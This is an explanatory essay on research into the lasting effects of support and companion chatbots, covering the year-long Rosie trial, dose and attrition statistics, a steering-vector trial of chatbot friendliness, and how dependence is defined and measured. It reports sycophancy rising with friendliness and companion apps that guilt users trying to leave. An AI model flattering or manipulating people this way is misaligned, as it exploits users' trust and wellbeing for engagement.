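Quan and colleagues' study of the companion PAIR covers repeated use, but it had 19 participants and no control group. On a seven-point scale, participants' average rating of how helpful the conversations were rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. So perceived helpfulness did not decline within two weeks, at least among adults aged 18 to 33 who mostly knew AI well and had scheduled check-ins. One participant couldn't tell whether the companion had improved or they had become better at using it.

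Participants' opening accounts of what had happened to them shrank by about 3.4% a day and were roughly a third shorter by the end. Some people wrote less because they had learned which details the companion needed, but one woman shared less because it kept repeating its advice. A trial that used message length to measure engagement would not distinguish between these reasons.

PAIR's users reported better mood after conversations, but if the improvement was gone by morning, it could recur every evening for a year without making anyone's life happier. Researchers can detect this only by also measuring mood at times unrelated to the conversations, or by asking about the past two weeks, using a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9.

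Studies described as longitudinal can be even shorter than this one. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their sense of closeness to the AI changed mainly with repeated exposure, and much less with how much the chatbot tailored its replies. Five days can evidently change how people see a chatbot, but it is far too short to learn how the chatbot affects their lives.

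### A year with Rosie

One trial did last a year. It tested Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers about pregnancy, parenting and child development, so it offers personal advice more than companionship. Norell and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open*. The figures here come from Gallagher (2026), *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*.

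The researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. They randomly assigned half to Rosie and half to a book club that sent them children's books every month. These were the results after 12 months:

| Outcome | Rosie compared with the book club | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.10 points higher | 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher |
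| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.23 points lower | 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher |
| Moderate to severe anxiety | 1.06 times as common | 0.61 to 1.83 times |
| Moderate to severe depression | 1.28 times as common | 0.70 to 2.36 times |

Sleep, emergency visits, postpartum check-ups and use of effective contraception did not clearly differ either. Analyses covering the whole year agreed with the 12-month results, so there doesn't seem to have been an early benefit that faded.

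One difference favoured the book club. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those with Rosie reported 40% more pregnancy complications (interval 2% to 92%). This difference did not appear in the whole-year analyses. The researchers suggested that Rosie may have made women more aware of symptoms, or that the result was due to chance.

This trial differs in more than length from Heinz and colleagues' trial of Therabot, which found a benefit of 3.7 PHQ-9 points at eight weeks. Therabot delivered therapy to people with clinical symptoms, and its control group was a waiting list. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the results, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots help for two months but not for a year.

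### What the year-long result rules out

A trial can find no effect either because there isn't one or because the trial couldn't detect it. The confidence interval helps to distinguish these cases. For depression, it runs from 1.05 points better with Rosie to 0.59 points worse. An average benefit of 2 points therefore fits the data very badly, as does one of 1.7 points, which is Kounali and colleagues' threshold for a noticeable improvement.

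An average benefit of half a point remains possible. The Rosie trial's interval also includes the lasting benefit that He and colleagues estimated, which would be about 0.6 to 0.8 points if the SD is 4 or 5. So the trial doesn't contradict their review, though many readers would take the review as positive and the trial as negative.

A large benefit for a few people could also fit this result. If one mother in five gained 4 points and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.8 points, well inside the interval.

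The trial is much less informative about serious depression. If 10 in every 100 mothers in the book club had moderate to severe depression after a year, the interval for Rosie would run from 7 to 24 in 100, which includes both a worthwhile reduction and more than a doubling.

Few participants had much room to improve, since their median scores when they joined were only 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7. Rosie might still have helped prevent depression after the birth, but Norell and colleagues designed the trial to detect moderate effects and acknowledged that it could have missed smaller ones. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot affects someone who is already depressed, or a caregiver whose situation gets harder every month.

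The Rosie trial is also a poor guide to heavy use. Although 98.4% of the chatbot group asked Rosie at least one question, one question in a year is too little to count as support. The researchers paid 50 cents per question up to a limit of $45, which covers 90 questions, or fewer than two a week. Asking about a rash or a feeding problem twice a week is very different from confiding in a chatbot every night. Participants who used Rosie more scored 1.63 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, but anxious mothers may have more questions.

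Whether the benefits last may also depend on the technology. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* describes a pilot in early 2023, when the app took its answers from a knowledge base. The main trial began enrolling people in October 2023 and finished in December 2025. Newer chatbots hold much better conversations, which could make them more helpful over a year or harder to give up.

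Finally, the interval describes Rosie's advantage over a book club whose members received a book each month and could contact the study's staff. Norell and colleagues noted that this may have narrowed the difference between the groups. The trial is good evidence that an app like Rosie won't improve the average mood of mostly well new mothers noticeably more than a modest alternative would. It doesn't show that a year of conversation with a modern chatbot has no effect on people in distress.

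### How dropouts can create or hide a lasting effect

Attrition can distort a randomised comparison in either direction. Suppose researchers give 100 caregivers a chatbot and put another 100 in a control group. After a year, half of the control group are coping, with an average PHQ-9 score of 6, and half are struggling, with an average of 14, so the group's average is 10. If the chatbot has no effect, the chatbot group has the same scores. If it works, everyone in the chatbot group scores 2 points lower.

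| What happens | Chatbot average | Control average | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, everyone answers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| No effect, 30 struggling chatbot users drop out | 8.3 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Benefit of 2 points, everyone answers | 8.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Benefit of 2 points, 30 struggling controls drop out | 8.0 | 8.3 | 0.3 |

In the second row, dropouts make it look as if the benefit lasted, and in the fourth they almost hide a real lasting benefit. The second case could easily happen if researchers sent the final questionnaire through the app, because people who found the chatbot useless would have deleted it. The fourth could happen if struggling caregivers lost patience with a study that had given them nothing.

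A comparison can be unfair even when dropout rates are equal. For example, if each group starts with 100 people and the chatbot has no effect, but 30 struggling people leave the chatbot group and 30 who are coping leave the control group, the average scores become 8.3 for the chatbot group and 11.7 for the control group. Lower scores are better, so the chatbot seems to help by 3.4 points.

Dropout has been heavy in some of the trials. In He and colleagues' review, 58% of people in the control groups and 39% in the treatment groups left before the programmes ended. But one trial, which lost 83% of its 2,668 participants, accounts for more than three-quarters of those dropouts. Across the other trials that reported dropout, about a fifth of participants left, which is still enough to distort a small effect.

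An intention-to-treat analysis doesn't solve this by itself, because it needs a final score for everyone, including people who never sent one. Some researchers fill the gap with each person's last recorded score, which can make a brief benefit look lasting. If a caregiver feels better at week four, drops out and is as depressed as before by month six, her week-four score is still used as her 12-month score.

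A better check is to fill in the missing scores with pessimistic values and see whether the benefit remains. In the second row of the table, the 30 missing chatbot users are each given a score of 14, the average for people who are struggling. This brings the chatbot group's average back to 10.0, and the benefit disappears.

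## How does the effect change with the amount and kind of use?

In the year-long Rosie trial, a woman who asked one question counted the same as a woman who asked ninety. That is the right way to estimate the effect of offering a chatbot, but a caregiver who already has one needs to know whether ten minutes a night would do her more good than ninety, and whether she is better off with a chatbot that behaves like a friend or like a tool.

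### What counts as a dose

Dose is the amount of support someone receives. Drug researchers can measure it in milligrams. In 1986 the psychologist Kenneth Howard and three colleagues proposed treating one session of psychotherapy like one unit of medicine, and psychotherapy researchers have mostly counted sessions since. Payne, Stringer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions* that a session is only a rough measure of whatever in the therapy helps. For example, a patient may learn a useful technique in one session and spend the next on unrelated complaints.

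Chatbot sessions rarely have a fixed length. A caregiver who talks to a chatbot for 90 minutes every Sunday and one who talks to it for 13 minutes every night use it for about the same time each week, but only the second has a nightly habit. "Dose" can refer to the amount of use or to the strength of a feature, such as how warmly the chatbot behaves.

With any of these measures, researchers can attribute a later difference in wellbeing to the dose if they randomly assign some users to 30 minutes a day and others to 10, but not if users choose their own amount.

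### How many sessions of therapy are enough?

Howard and his colleagues pooled data on 2,431 psychotherapy patients from 15 studies. *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?*, a review, reports that about half had measurably improved by the eighth session and about three-quarters by the 26th. So about twice as many patients improved in the first eight sessions as in the next 18. The researchers fitted a curve in which benefit rises with the logarithm of the number of sessions, so each doubling, such as from 4 to 8 or from 8 to 16, adds about the same benefit.

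Michael Barkham and his colleagues offered a rival explanation in 1996, called the "good enough level". In Howard's account the length of therapy determines progress, but they argued that progress determines the length, because people stop when they feel well enough, and that this alone could produce Howard's curve. Suppose 100 patients each improve at their own steady pace, and 40 recover by session 4, another 30 by session 8 and the last 30 by session 20. The share who have recovered rises quickly and then flattens, although no patient got less out of the later sessions than the earlier ones.

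The two accounts imply opposite advice for someone who has had 20 sessions without recovering. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) covered 15 studies with 114,123 patients in total. It found no overall link between length of therapy and outcome, though the estimate was very imprecise (a correlation of −0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.70 to 0.36). People who stayed in therapy longer had started with somewhat worse symptoms and improved more slowly. This fits the good-enough account, but 14 of the 15 studies used routine records of therapy whose length patients and therapists had mostly decided together.

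The exception was Barkham's own trial. In *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression*, Barkham, Rees and colleagues analysed 212 depressed people randomly assigned to 8 or 16 sessions. According to Payne and colleagues, patients improved steadily from session to session, but the pace depended on the total number of sessions. Because assignment was random, quick recoverers choosing the shorter course can't explain this. Patients and therapists may work faster when they know they have only eight sessions, a deadline that users of an always-available chatbot don't have.

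Later research hasn't produced a reliable number. The Canadian depression guideline, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, suggests 12 to 16 sessions for most patients but says the relationship between sessions and improvement remains unclear. It also reports better results from two sessions a week than from one, so the spacing of sessions may matter as well as their number. For digital treatments, *Dose-response relationship in digital psychological therapies for people with psychosis* tested six measures of dose, including the number of sessions and total therapy time, and none predicted how well a treatment worked. But that analysis compared different trials, and the longer programmes may have enrolled people who were harder to help.

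### Days with and without day care

Steven Zarit, who developed the burden questionnaire, studied dose in adult day care, where centres look after people with dementia for several hours at a time so that their caregivers can rest, work or see friends. Researchers learn little about the effects of regular day care from a family that tries a centre for one morning and gives up, so Zarit, Stephens and colleagues (1998) compared caregivers who used substantial amounts of day care with caregivers who used none. After three months, the day care group reported less overload, strain, depression and anger. After a year, it still reported less overload and depression.

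Requiring a minimum amount of use ensures that a study tests the support and not just the offer of it. But it also selects families who got on well with day care, and the researchers hadn't assigned anyone at random. *Adult day service use and reductions in caregiving hours* (Gaugler, Jarrott and colleagues) partly addresses this problem by comparing 169 users in New Jersey with 231 caregivers in a part of Ohio where day care was scarce, so most of the comparison group had probably not turned it down. The New Jersey caregivers had still chosen to use it. *Effectiveness of day care in supporting family caregivers of people with dementia* (Maffioletti, Baptista and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 21 studies, none of which was a randomised trial.

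*Effects of adult day care on daily stress of caregivers* (2011), a later study by Zarit's group, compared the same 121 caregivers over time. They kept diaries before their relative first went to a day care centre, and then on days with and without day care one and two months later. Before day care began, caregivers faced stressful behaviour or demands for just over two hours a day. On day care days this fell to 75 minutes after one month and 52 after two, while on other days it hardly changed. Most of the drop came from the relative being out of the house, but there were also fewer behaviour problems that evening and better sleep that night.

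*The effects of adult day care services on family caregivers' daily stress*, a second diary study by Zarit, Kim and colleagues, followed 173 caregivers for eight days in a row. On day care days, they had fewer stressful experiences with their relative and more pleasant events, but more stress from the rest of their lives. *Taking a Break*, by Wylie, Kim and colleagues (2019), measured hours away from caring. Caregivers had about 7.1 hours on day care days and 1.7 on other days. More hours went with more positive mood, but not with less negative mood or fewer health symptoms.

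Comparing a caregiver with herself controls for things that stay the same from day to day, such as her income or how ill her husband is, but not for differences between the days. This is a modest problem for day care, which families usually arrange in advance, but a much bigger one for a chatbot, which a caregiver may open because the day has gone badly. Her chatbot days would then look worse than her other days even if every conversation helped. Diaries of single days also can't show effects that build up over months, which Zarit's group named as a subject for future research.

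### Why the amount people choose is misleading

Distress can affect how much people use a chatbot, as well as whether they use one. If 100 struggling caregivers average 14 on the PHQ-9 and talk to a chatbot for an hour a night, while 100 who are coping average 6 and talk for ten minutes, the heavy users will score 8 points worse even if the chatbot has no effect.

Researchers can correct this version of the problem by adjusting for how depressed people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events. If a husband breaks his hip in the third week, his wife will probably become more depressed and talk to the chatbot more, and researchers couldn't have predicted this from her first questionnaire.

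Selection can also make heavy use look more beneficial than it is, if the caregivers who keep up a nightly routine are the ones who were coping anyway. It could have done the same for befriending in BECCA. These biases can occur together, and usage data alone can't show which is stronger. They could affect the link between heavy use and worse outcomes in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, because participants chose how long to talk.

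### The effect on people who take up an offer

A randomised trial can say something about use, as well as about the offer, if researchers know how many people took the offer up. In the BECCA trial of befriending, 52% of carers accepted a volunteer. BECCA found no benefit, but suppose that the offer of a befriender had lowered depression by an average of 0.5 points. If the offer did nothing for the 48% who declined, the whole average must come from the others:

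0.5 = (0.52 × effect on those who accepted) + (0.48 × 0)

Dividing both sides by 0.52 gives an effect of about 0.96 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. Compliers are people who use the support if researchers offer it and don't use it otherwise. This table shows how it works, with invented depression scores:

| | Would accept (52%) | Would decline (48%) | Everyone |
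|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 7.00 | 9.00 | 7.96 |
| Offered a befriender | 6.04 | 9.00 | 7.46 |
| Benefit | 0.96 | 0 | 0.50 |

If researchers instead compared only the carers who accepted (6.04) with the whole control group (7.96), they would get a difference of 1.92 points, twice the true effect. Dividing by uptake avoids this mistake without requiring researchers to identify the 52% of the control group who would have accepted.

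When some of the control group find the same support for themselves, the divisor is the difference in uptake between the groups:

complier average causal effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in uptake

Almost anyone can open a chatbot, so people in a trial's control group may use one too. If 52% of the chatbot group and 30% of the control group used one, the difference would be 22 percentage points. Dividing an average effect of 0.5 points by that difference would imply an effect of about 2.3 points on compliers, the people who used a chatbot only because they were assigned to.

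The calculation is valid only if the offer is made at random, the offer changes how many people use the support, and one person's offer does not affect anyone else's outcome. It also requires that nobody does the opposite of what researchers intend, for example by using a chatbot only because they were told not to. The hardest assumption to defend is that the offer affects outcomes only through use, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. If having a chatbot available reassures people who never use it, as the NYU programme's telephone line reassured some caregivers who never rang it, the calculation would wrongly count that reassurance as an effect of the conversations.

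Researchers also have to decide what counts as use. Only 32% of BECCA's carers had a befriender for six months or more, and dividing the 0.5 points by 0.32 gives about 1.6 points. But that figure is right only if shorter periods of befriending did no good. Dividing also doesn't make the result more certain. If the confidence interval for the 0.5 points ran from 0.6 points worse to 1.6 better, the interval for compliers would run from about 1.2 worse to 3.1 better.

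The same method can estimate the benefit per session. If people offered a therapy attend ten sessions on average, the control group attends none, and the therapy group ends up 2 points better, each session appears to be worth 0.2 points. Payne and colleagues warn that this treats every session as equally useful. Comparing two randomised groups can't show whether the benefit rises steadily with more sessions, levels off, or peaks and then declines. They conclude that it is best to randomly assign people to different doses, which psychotherapy researchers seldom do.

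### A trial that varied how friendly a chatbot was

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied one kind of dose, how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user. At the friendly end, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the other end it was cold and formal.

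The simplest way to change a chatbot's manner is to give it written instructions, but users can often undo these by asking it to behave differently. The researchers used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, so that adding the vector made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. A multiplier, λ (lambda), sets the strength:

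steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is friendliest at +1 and is coldest at −1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, the steered model hardly changed, but models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

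For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether people talked about emotional and personal matters or debated British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

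The table compares people at the two friendly settings with people at the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100 except the last two, which are in SDs:

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
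| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate friendliness setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. If the researchers had tested only the two extremes, they would have missed this peak. They tested only five settings, so the true peak could lie some way to either side of 0.5.

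The chatbot's memory made little difference, though participants clearly noticed it. Even without memory, people thought the friendly versions knew them better than the cold ones did.

### Liking fell while sadness rose

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because ratings of the friendly chatbots fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. A developer who tunes a model on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot after a month.

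Attachment grew even as people felt less understood over the weeks. Their sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster when the AI was set to be friendlier. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a stronger urge to play while enjoying it less.

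They then sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at stopping rose or fell. Both rose for 45%, both fell for 18%, and liking rose while sadness fell for 14%. The remaining 23% liked the chatbot less but were sadder to stop, which the researchers call a dependency profile. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person would show this profile. Discussing emotional rather than political topics had the same effect. For people who used a friendly chatbot to discuss emotional topics, they estimated one extra person in every 11.

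The friendly versions lifted mood slightly more than the cold ones just after a conversation, but that advantage shrank over the month. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into scores for emotional and social health, and neither score differed clearly between friendly and cold settings. The interval for emotional health excludes an average difference of more than 0.05 SD, which would be a quarter of a point on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire if its SD were 5.

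People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated politics (interval 0.01 to 0.11 worse). Most people wouldn't notice a difference that small. Compared with the single-session group, people who talked about their feelings were about the same and people who debated politics were 0.09 SD better, so the difference doesn't show that the emotional conversations did harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that these conversations may have been more a missed opportunity than a harm. The interval printed beside the 0.09 runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which is not centred even roughly on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

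### How far the results reach

Participants were randomly assigned a friendliness setting, so the trial is strong evidence about friendliness. Its evidence about the amount of use is weak because participants were not randomly assigned to the four-week or single-session trial. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for one conversation. Everyone in both trials used the chatbot, so the finding that a month of use brought no benefit rests on this weaker comparison between the two groups. Conversations in the longer trial were also short and scheduled, so the results don't show how talking for ninety minutes a night would affect a caregiver.

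Participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks. The pay helped keep 91% of those who started until the end, which protected the comparison between settings. But it also kept people talking to a cold chatbot that they might otherwise have deleted on the first day, and they could grow to like it only because they stayed. Some may also have been sad to lose the money, but that can't explain why people with the friendlier versions were sadder, because everyone earned the same rate.

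Timing is a more serious problem for the evidence on attachment. The sadness question asked whether people were sad that their conversations were "finished this week". The conversations resumed on Monday after each of the first three weeks but ended permanently after the fourth. Kirk and colleagues report that the final week drove the rise in sadness. Part of the apparent steady growth in attachment may therefore be a reaction to the conversations ending.

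The dependency profile inherits this problem and has others. It depends only on the direction of change, not the size, so someone whose liking fell by one point while her sadness rose by two could qualify. The statistical model also pulls each person's trend towards the group average, which was rising for sadness, so people with erratic answers would tend to count as increasingly sad. The difference between friendly and cold settings was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. The profile is also not a diagnosis, because people could qualify without losing sleep, neglecting other people or trying and failing to stop.

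The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. In benchmark tests, the model's sycophancy score, which measures how readily it agrees with users or flatters them, rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Those settings are more extreme than any in the trial, but the trend suggests that the friendlier versions were also more sycophantic, so people may have become attached to being told they were right.

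The model was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024 that is far smaller than today's leading systems. People might tire of a better conversationalist more slowly, or put up with more friendliness from it. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.3, not far below the setting that produced the most attachment. Four weeks may also be too short to detect an effect on wellbeing, since the NYU programme's effect on depression took eight months to appear.

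### Assigning the amount of use by chance

The most direct way to study the effect of the amount of use is to randomise daily time limits. A trial could limit some users to 10 minutes a day and others to 30, and leave the rest without a limit. Researchers would then compare users by the limit they were assigned, whether or not they reached it.

A cap on daily use doesn't affect people who would have stayed below it. Suppose one user in ten talks for more than 30 minutes a day, and a 30-minute cap lowers those users' PHQ-9 scores by 2 points. The average benefit across all users is then 0.2 points. With an SD of 5, researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If they enrolled only people who already talked for more than 30 minutes a day, about 100 in each group would be enough.

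Caps also have practical problems. A user who reaches the limit can open a different chatbot, so researchers have to measure all AI use, not just use of the app they control. A limit could cut somebody off in the middle of a crisis, so an ethics committee would probably insist on an exception and a route to human help. A cap may also annoy people enough to affect their mood, separately from any effect of using the chatbot less.

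In a randomised encouragement trial, everyone can use the chatbot as much as they like, but a random half receive an evening reminder. Suppose the reminder raises the share who use it at least three nights a week from 30% to 45%, and the average depression score is 0.15 points lower in that half. Dividing the 0.15-point difference in depression by the 0.15 increase in the share of regular users gives an estimated benefit of 1 point for the people whom the reminder persuaded. The estimate doesn't apply to people who would have used the chatbot every night anyway.

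A friendly reminder might also cheer people up or irritate them without leading to any conversation, which would violate the exclusion restriction. Sending the other half an equally friendly message about something unrelated would reduce this problem. Sample size is a bigger obstacle, because detecting a 0.15-point difference would require about 17,000 people in each half. A company with millions of users could easily reach that many, but most universities could not. Messages can also encourage less use, for example by suggesting that people stop for the night.

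Factorial trials vary several things at once. Researchers could randomise 800 caregivers to a 20-minute cap or none, to a warm or a plain style, and to a chatbot that mainly listens or one that works through problems. Each of the eight combinations would have 100 people, but the test of each feature would use all 800, because 400 have a cap and 400 don't, and the same holds for style and type of support. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect an interaction between two features, such as a warm style doing harm only when use is unlimited, as it does to detect an equally large effect of a single feature.

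A trial that tests only two levels of a feature can't show whether the effect peaks between them, so at least one feature usually needs three or more levels. The factorial trial by Kirk and colleagues had five levels of friendliness, two kinds of topic, and memory on or off, which makes 20 combinations. Randomly assigning people to one of two daily time limits as well would double that to 40, and would begin to show whether a chatbot that leaves people no worse off at ten minutes a day also leaves them no worse off at ninety.

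## When does reliance on support AI become dependence?

The amount of time someone spends with a chatbot can't settle whether they are dependent on it, even if they are a caregiver who talks to it for ninety minutes every night. People use most useful things often and miss them when they are gone. For example, wearing glasses all day and panicking when they break is a sign of poor eyesight rather than addiction.

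Suppose another woman, Ruth, also looks after a husband with dementia. She joined a programme like NYU's that let families phone a counsellor for as long as they took part. She has rung the same counsellor for six years, and in a bad week she rings every day. Most people would call this good support. So if our caregiver's chatbot is a problem, it must be for some reason other than how often she uses it or how much she would miss it.

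"Dependence" can mean that someone has symptoms like those of addiction, that she wants something out of proportion to the good it does her, or that she can no longer cope without it. Whether each of the two women counts as dependent will vary with the meaning researchers choose.

### Symptoms like those of addiction

Questionnaires about problematic use of the internet, smartphones and games take their symptoms from diagnoses of substance and behavioural disorders. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) lists the usual ones: preoccupation, discomfort when the technology is unavailable, needing more of it for the same satisfaction, losing control of the time spent on it, doing worse at work or socially, losing interest in other things, and using it to escape a bad mood.

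Ruth has several of these symptoms. She rings when she feels low, she rings more than she did six years ago, and she would be distressed if the line closed. She rings more because her husband is more ill, though the increase looks like a drinker's rising tolerance. If we only counted symptoms, she might look as dependent as our caregiver.

The two women differ more clearly in how much control they have and whether the rest of their lives suffers. Ruth hangs up once she knows what to do. The caregiver means to stop after ten minutes and is still typing at one in the morning, when she would otherwise be asleep. Suh and colleagues cite the researcher Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, who warned before ChatGPT existed against treating frequent use of a technology as a problem when people control their use and it doesn't disrupt their lives.

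### Wanting without benefit

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to like their chatbot less but were sadder to stop using it. This suggests that people can want to keep using a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. Enjoyment is also different from benefit. Our caregiver might dislike a conversation that gets her to ring the memory clinic and enjoy one that keeps her up half the night. The benefit is how much better off she is than she would have been without the chatbot.

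The NYU trial gives some reason to think the calls help Ruth, though it tested the phone line only as part of a package with counselling and support groups. Nobody knows whether our caregiver's conversations help her. She feels calmer after each one, but she might have felt just as calm after a night's sleep.

If low benefit were enough to make a habit dependence, many harmless habits would count, such as checking the weather forecast five times a day. So it also matters how strongly someone wants to use a chatbot and what the downsides are. A definition based only on benefit also misses someone who benefits a great deal from a chatbot every day but could no longer manage without it.

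### Losing the ability to cope

Someone with diabetes may be unable to live without insulin, but insulin didn't cause the diabetes. Similarly, Ruth would cope less well on her own today than six years ago, because her husband now needs far more care. To show that support has made someone less able to cope, researchers have to compare that person with similar people who never had it.

Human support can fail this test too. Ruth's counsellor might have spent the first year helping her practise asking her brother for help, which would have made her better able to manage alone. Or the counsellor might have made all the difficult phone calls herself, so that Ruth never learned to make them. A chatbot can also do either. If it drafts every message the caregiver sends her sister and always tells her whether a cough needs a doctor, the caregiver may lose the ability to judge such things herself, or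 keep it but stop trusting it.

### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers mostly measure dependence by asking people about it, and they took many of the questions from scales written for something else:

| Measure | What people rate | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Longing for the chatbot, loss of independence, self-deception | A scale about romantic partners |
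| Problematic use | Preoccupation, lost sleep, hiding their use, irritability without access, failed attempts to cut down | Scales of technology addiction, which drew on substance disorders |
| Attachment | Closeness, comfort in distress, grief if the AI were gone | Research on infants and parents, later extended to adults |

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that used the partner scale. The scale's questions about longing and lost independence make sense for a partner who can make demands or leave. But someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a tool may truthfully deny any longing for it and get a low score, even if she can no longer answer her sister's messages without its help.

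To measure problematic use, Fang and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both drew on the 11-question Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Drinking to relieve anxiety is a warning sign, but support AI is meant to relieve anxiety, so anyone it helps will score higher. Suh and colleagues added the statement "I become fully absorbed when using AI conversational agents", but absorption need not be a problem, since people also become absorbed in good novels.

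Averaging the answers makes this worse. Suppose a questionnaire has ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5. One woman gives a 5 to four statements about absorption and comfort and a 1 to the rest, so she averages 2.6. Another, whose life has suffered, gives a 5 to the three statements about losing sleep, neglecting tasks and hiding her use and a 1 to the rest, so she averages only 2.2.

In the study that introduced the problematic use scale, people with higher scores were also more depressed and distressed. Suh and colleagues take this as evidence that the scale captures more than heavy use. It may, but depressed people feel helpless more often, so they have more occasions to seek relief from a chatbot whether or not it harms them. Scores are also hard to compare across studies. Suh and colleagues dropped two questions because they overlapped with another dependence scale in their survey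 and also changed the answer options, so no published cut-off applies to their results.

Unlike dependence, attachment can be healthy. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes four markers of attachment: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort, and gaining the security to act independently. The last is close to the opposite of losing the ability to cope, but it is also the marker for which De Freitas finds the evidence on AI companions most tentative.

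The evidence for closeness and distress is stronger, at least for companion apps. Users of the companion app Replika felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less than the loss of a pet. But grieving for a pet isn't a disorder, so a scale that counts grief as dependence would wrongly classify grieving pet owners as having one.

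De Freitas also notes that users may stay out of guilt rather than need, a reason that none of these measures isolates. An audit of five major companion apps found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, including messages that made the AI seem hurt or neglected. A woman who already spends her days looking after her husband might find it particularly hard to close an app that seems to need her too. De Freitas recommends measuring users' sense of responsibility toward the AI separately from their search for comfort.

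### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT for four weeks in one of nine ways, combining three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three types of conversation. Some participants could talk about anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they felt grateful for, and the rest got an impersonal one. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

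In the paper's revised version, neither mode nor conversation type had a significant effect on loneliness or socialising. People given personal topics ended up slightly less dependent (coefficient −0.09, p = 0.05) and reported less problematic use. This is weak evidence against the common worry that personal conversations breed dependence, because the study made 16 comparisons and chance alone would produce about one result with a p-value that low. It compared two voices with text, and two types of topic with open conversation, on four outcomes.

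The trial provides little evidence about heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks, which is less than our caregiver spends in two nights. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished the trial, and those who disliked the chatbot or found it unsettling may have been more likely to leave.

People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. This result attracted the most attention, but the researchers assigned only the version at random, not the amount of use, so it doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes.

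Loneliness can also lead to use. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. The study found signs that loneliness led people to turn to chatbots for company, and that doing so may have made them lonelier. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the link between use and dependence also partly reflects how dependence was measured. Someone who reports losing control of her use will usually have used the chatbot a lot, so dependence scores would rise with minutes of use even if nobody came to harm.

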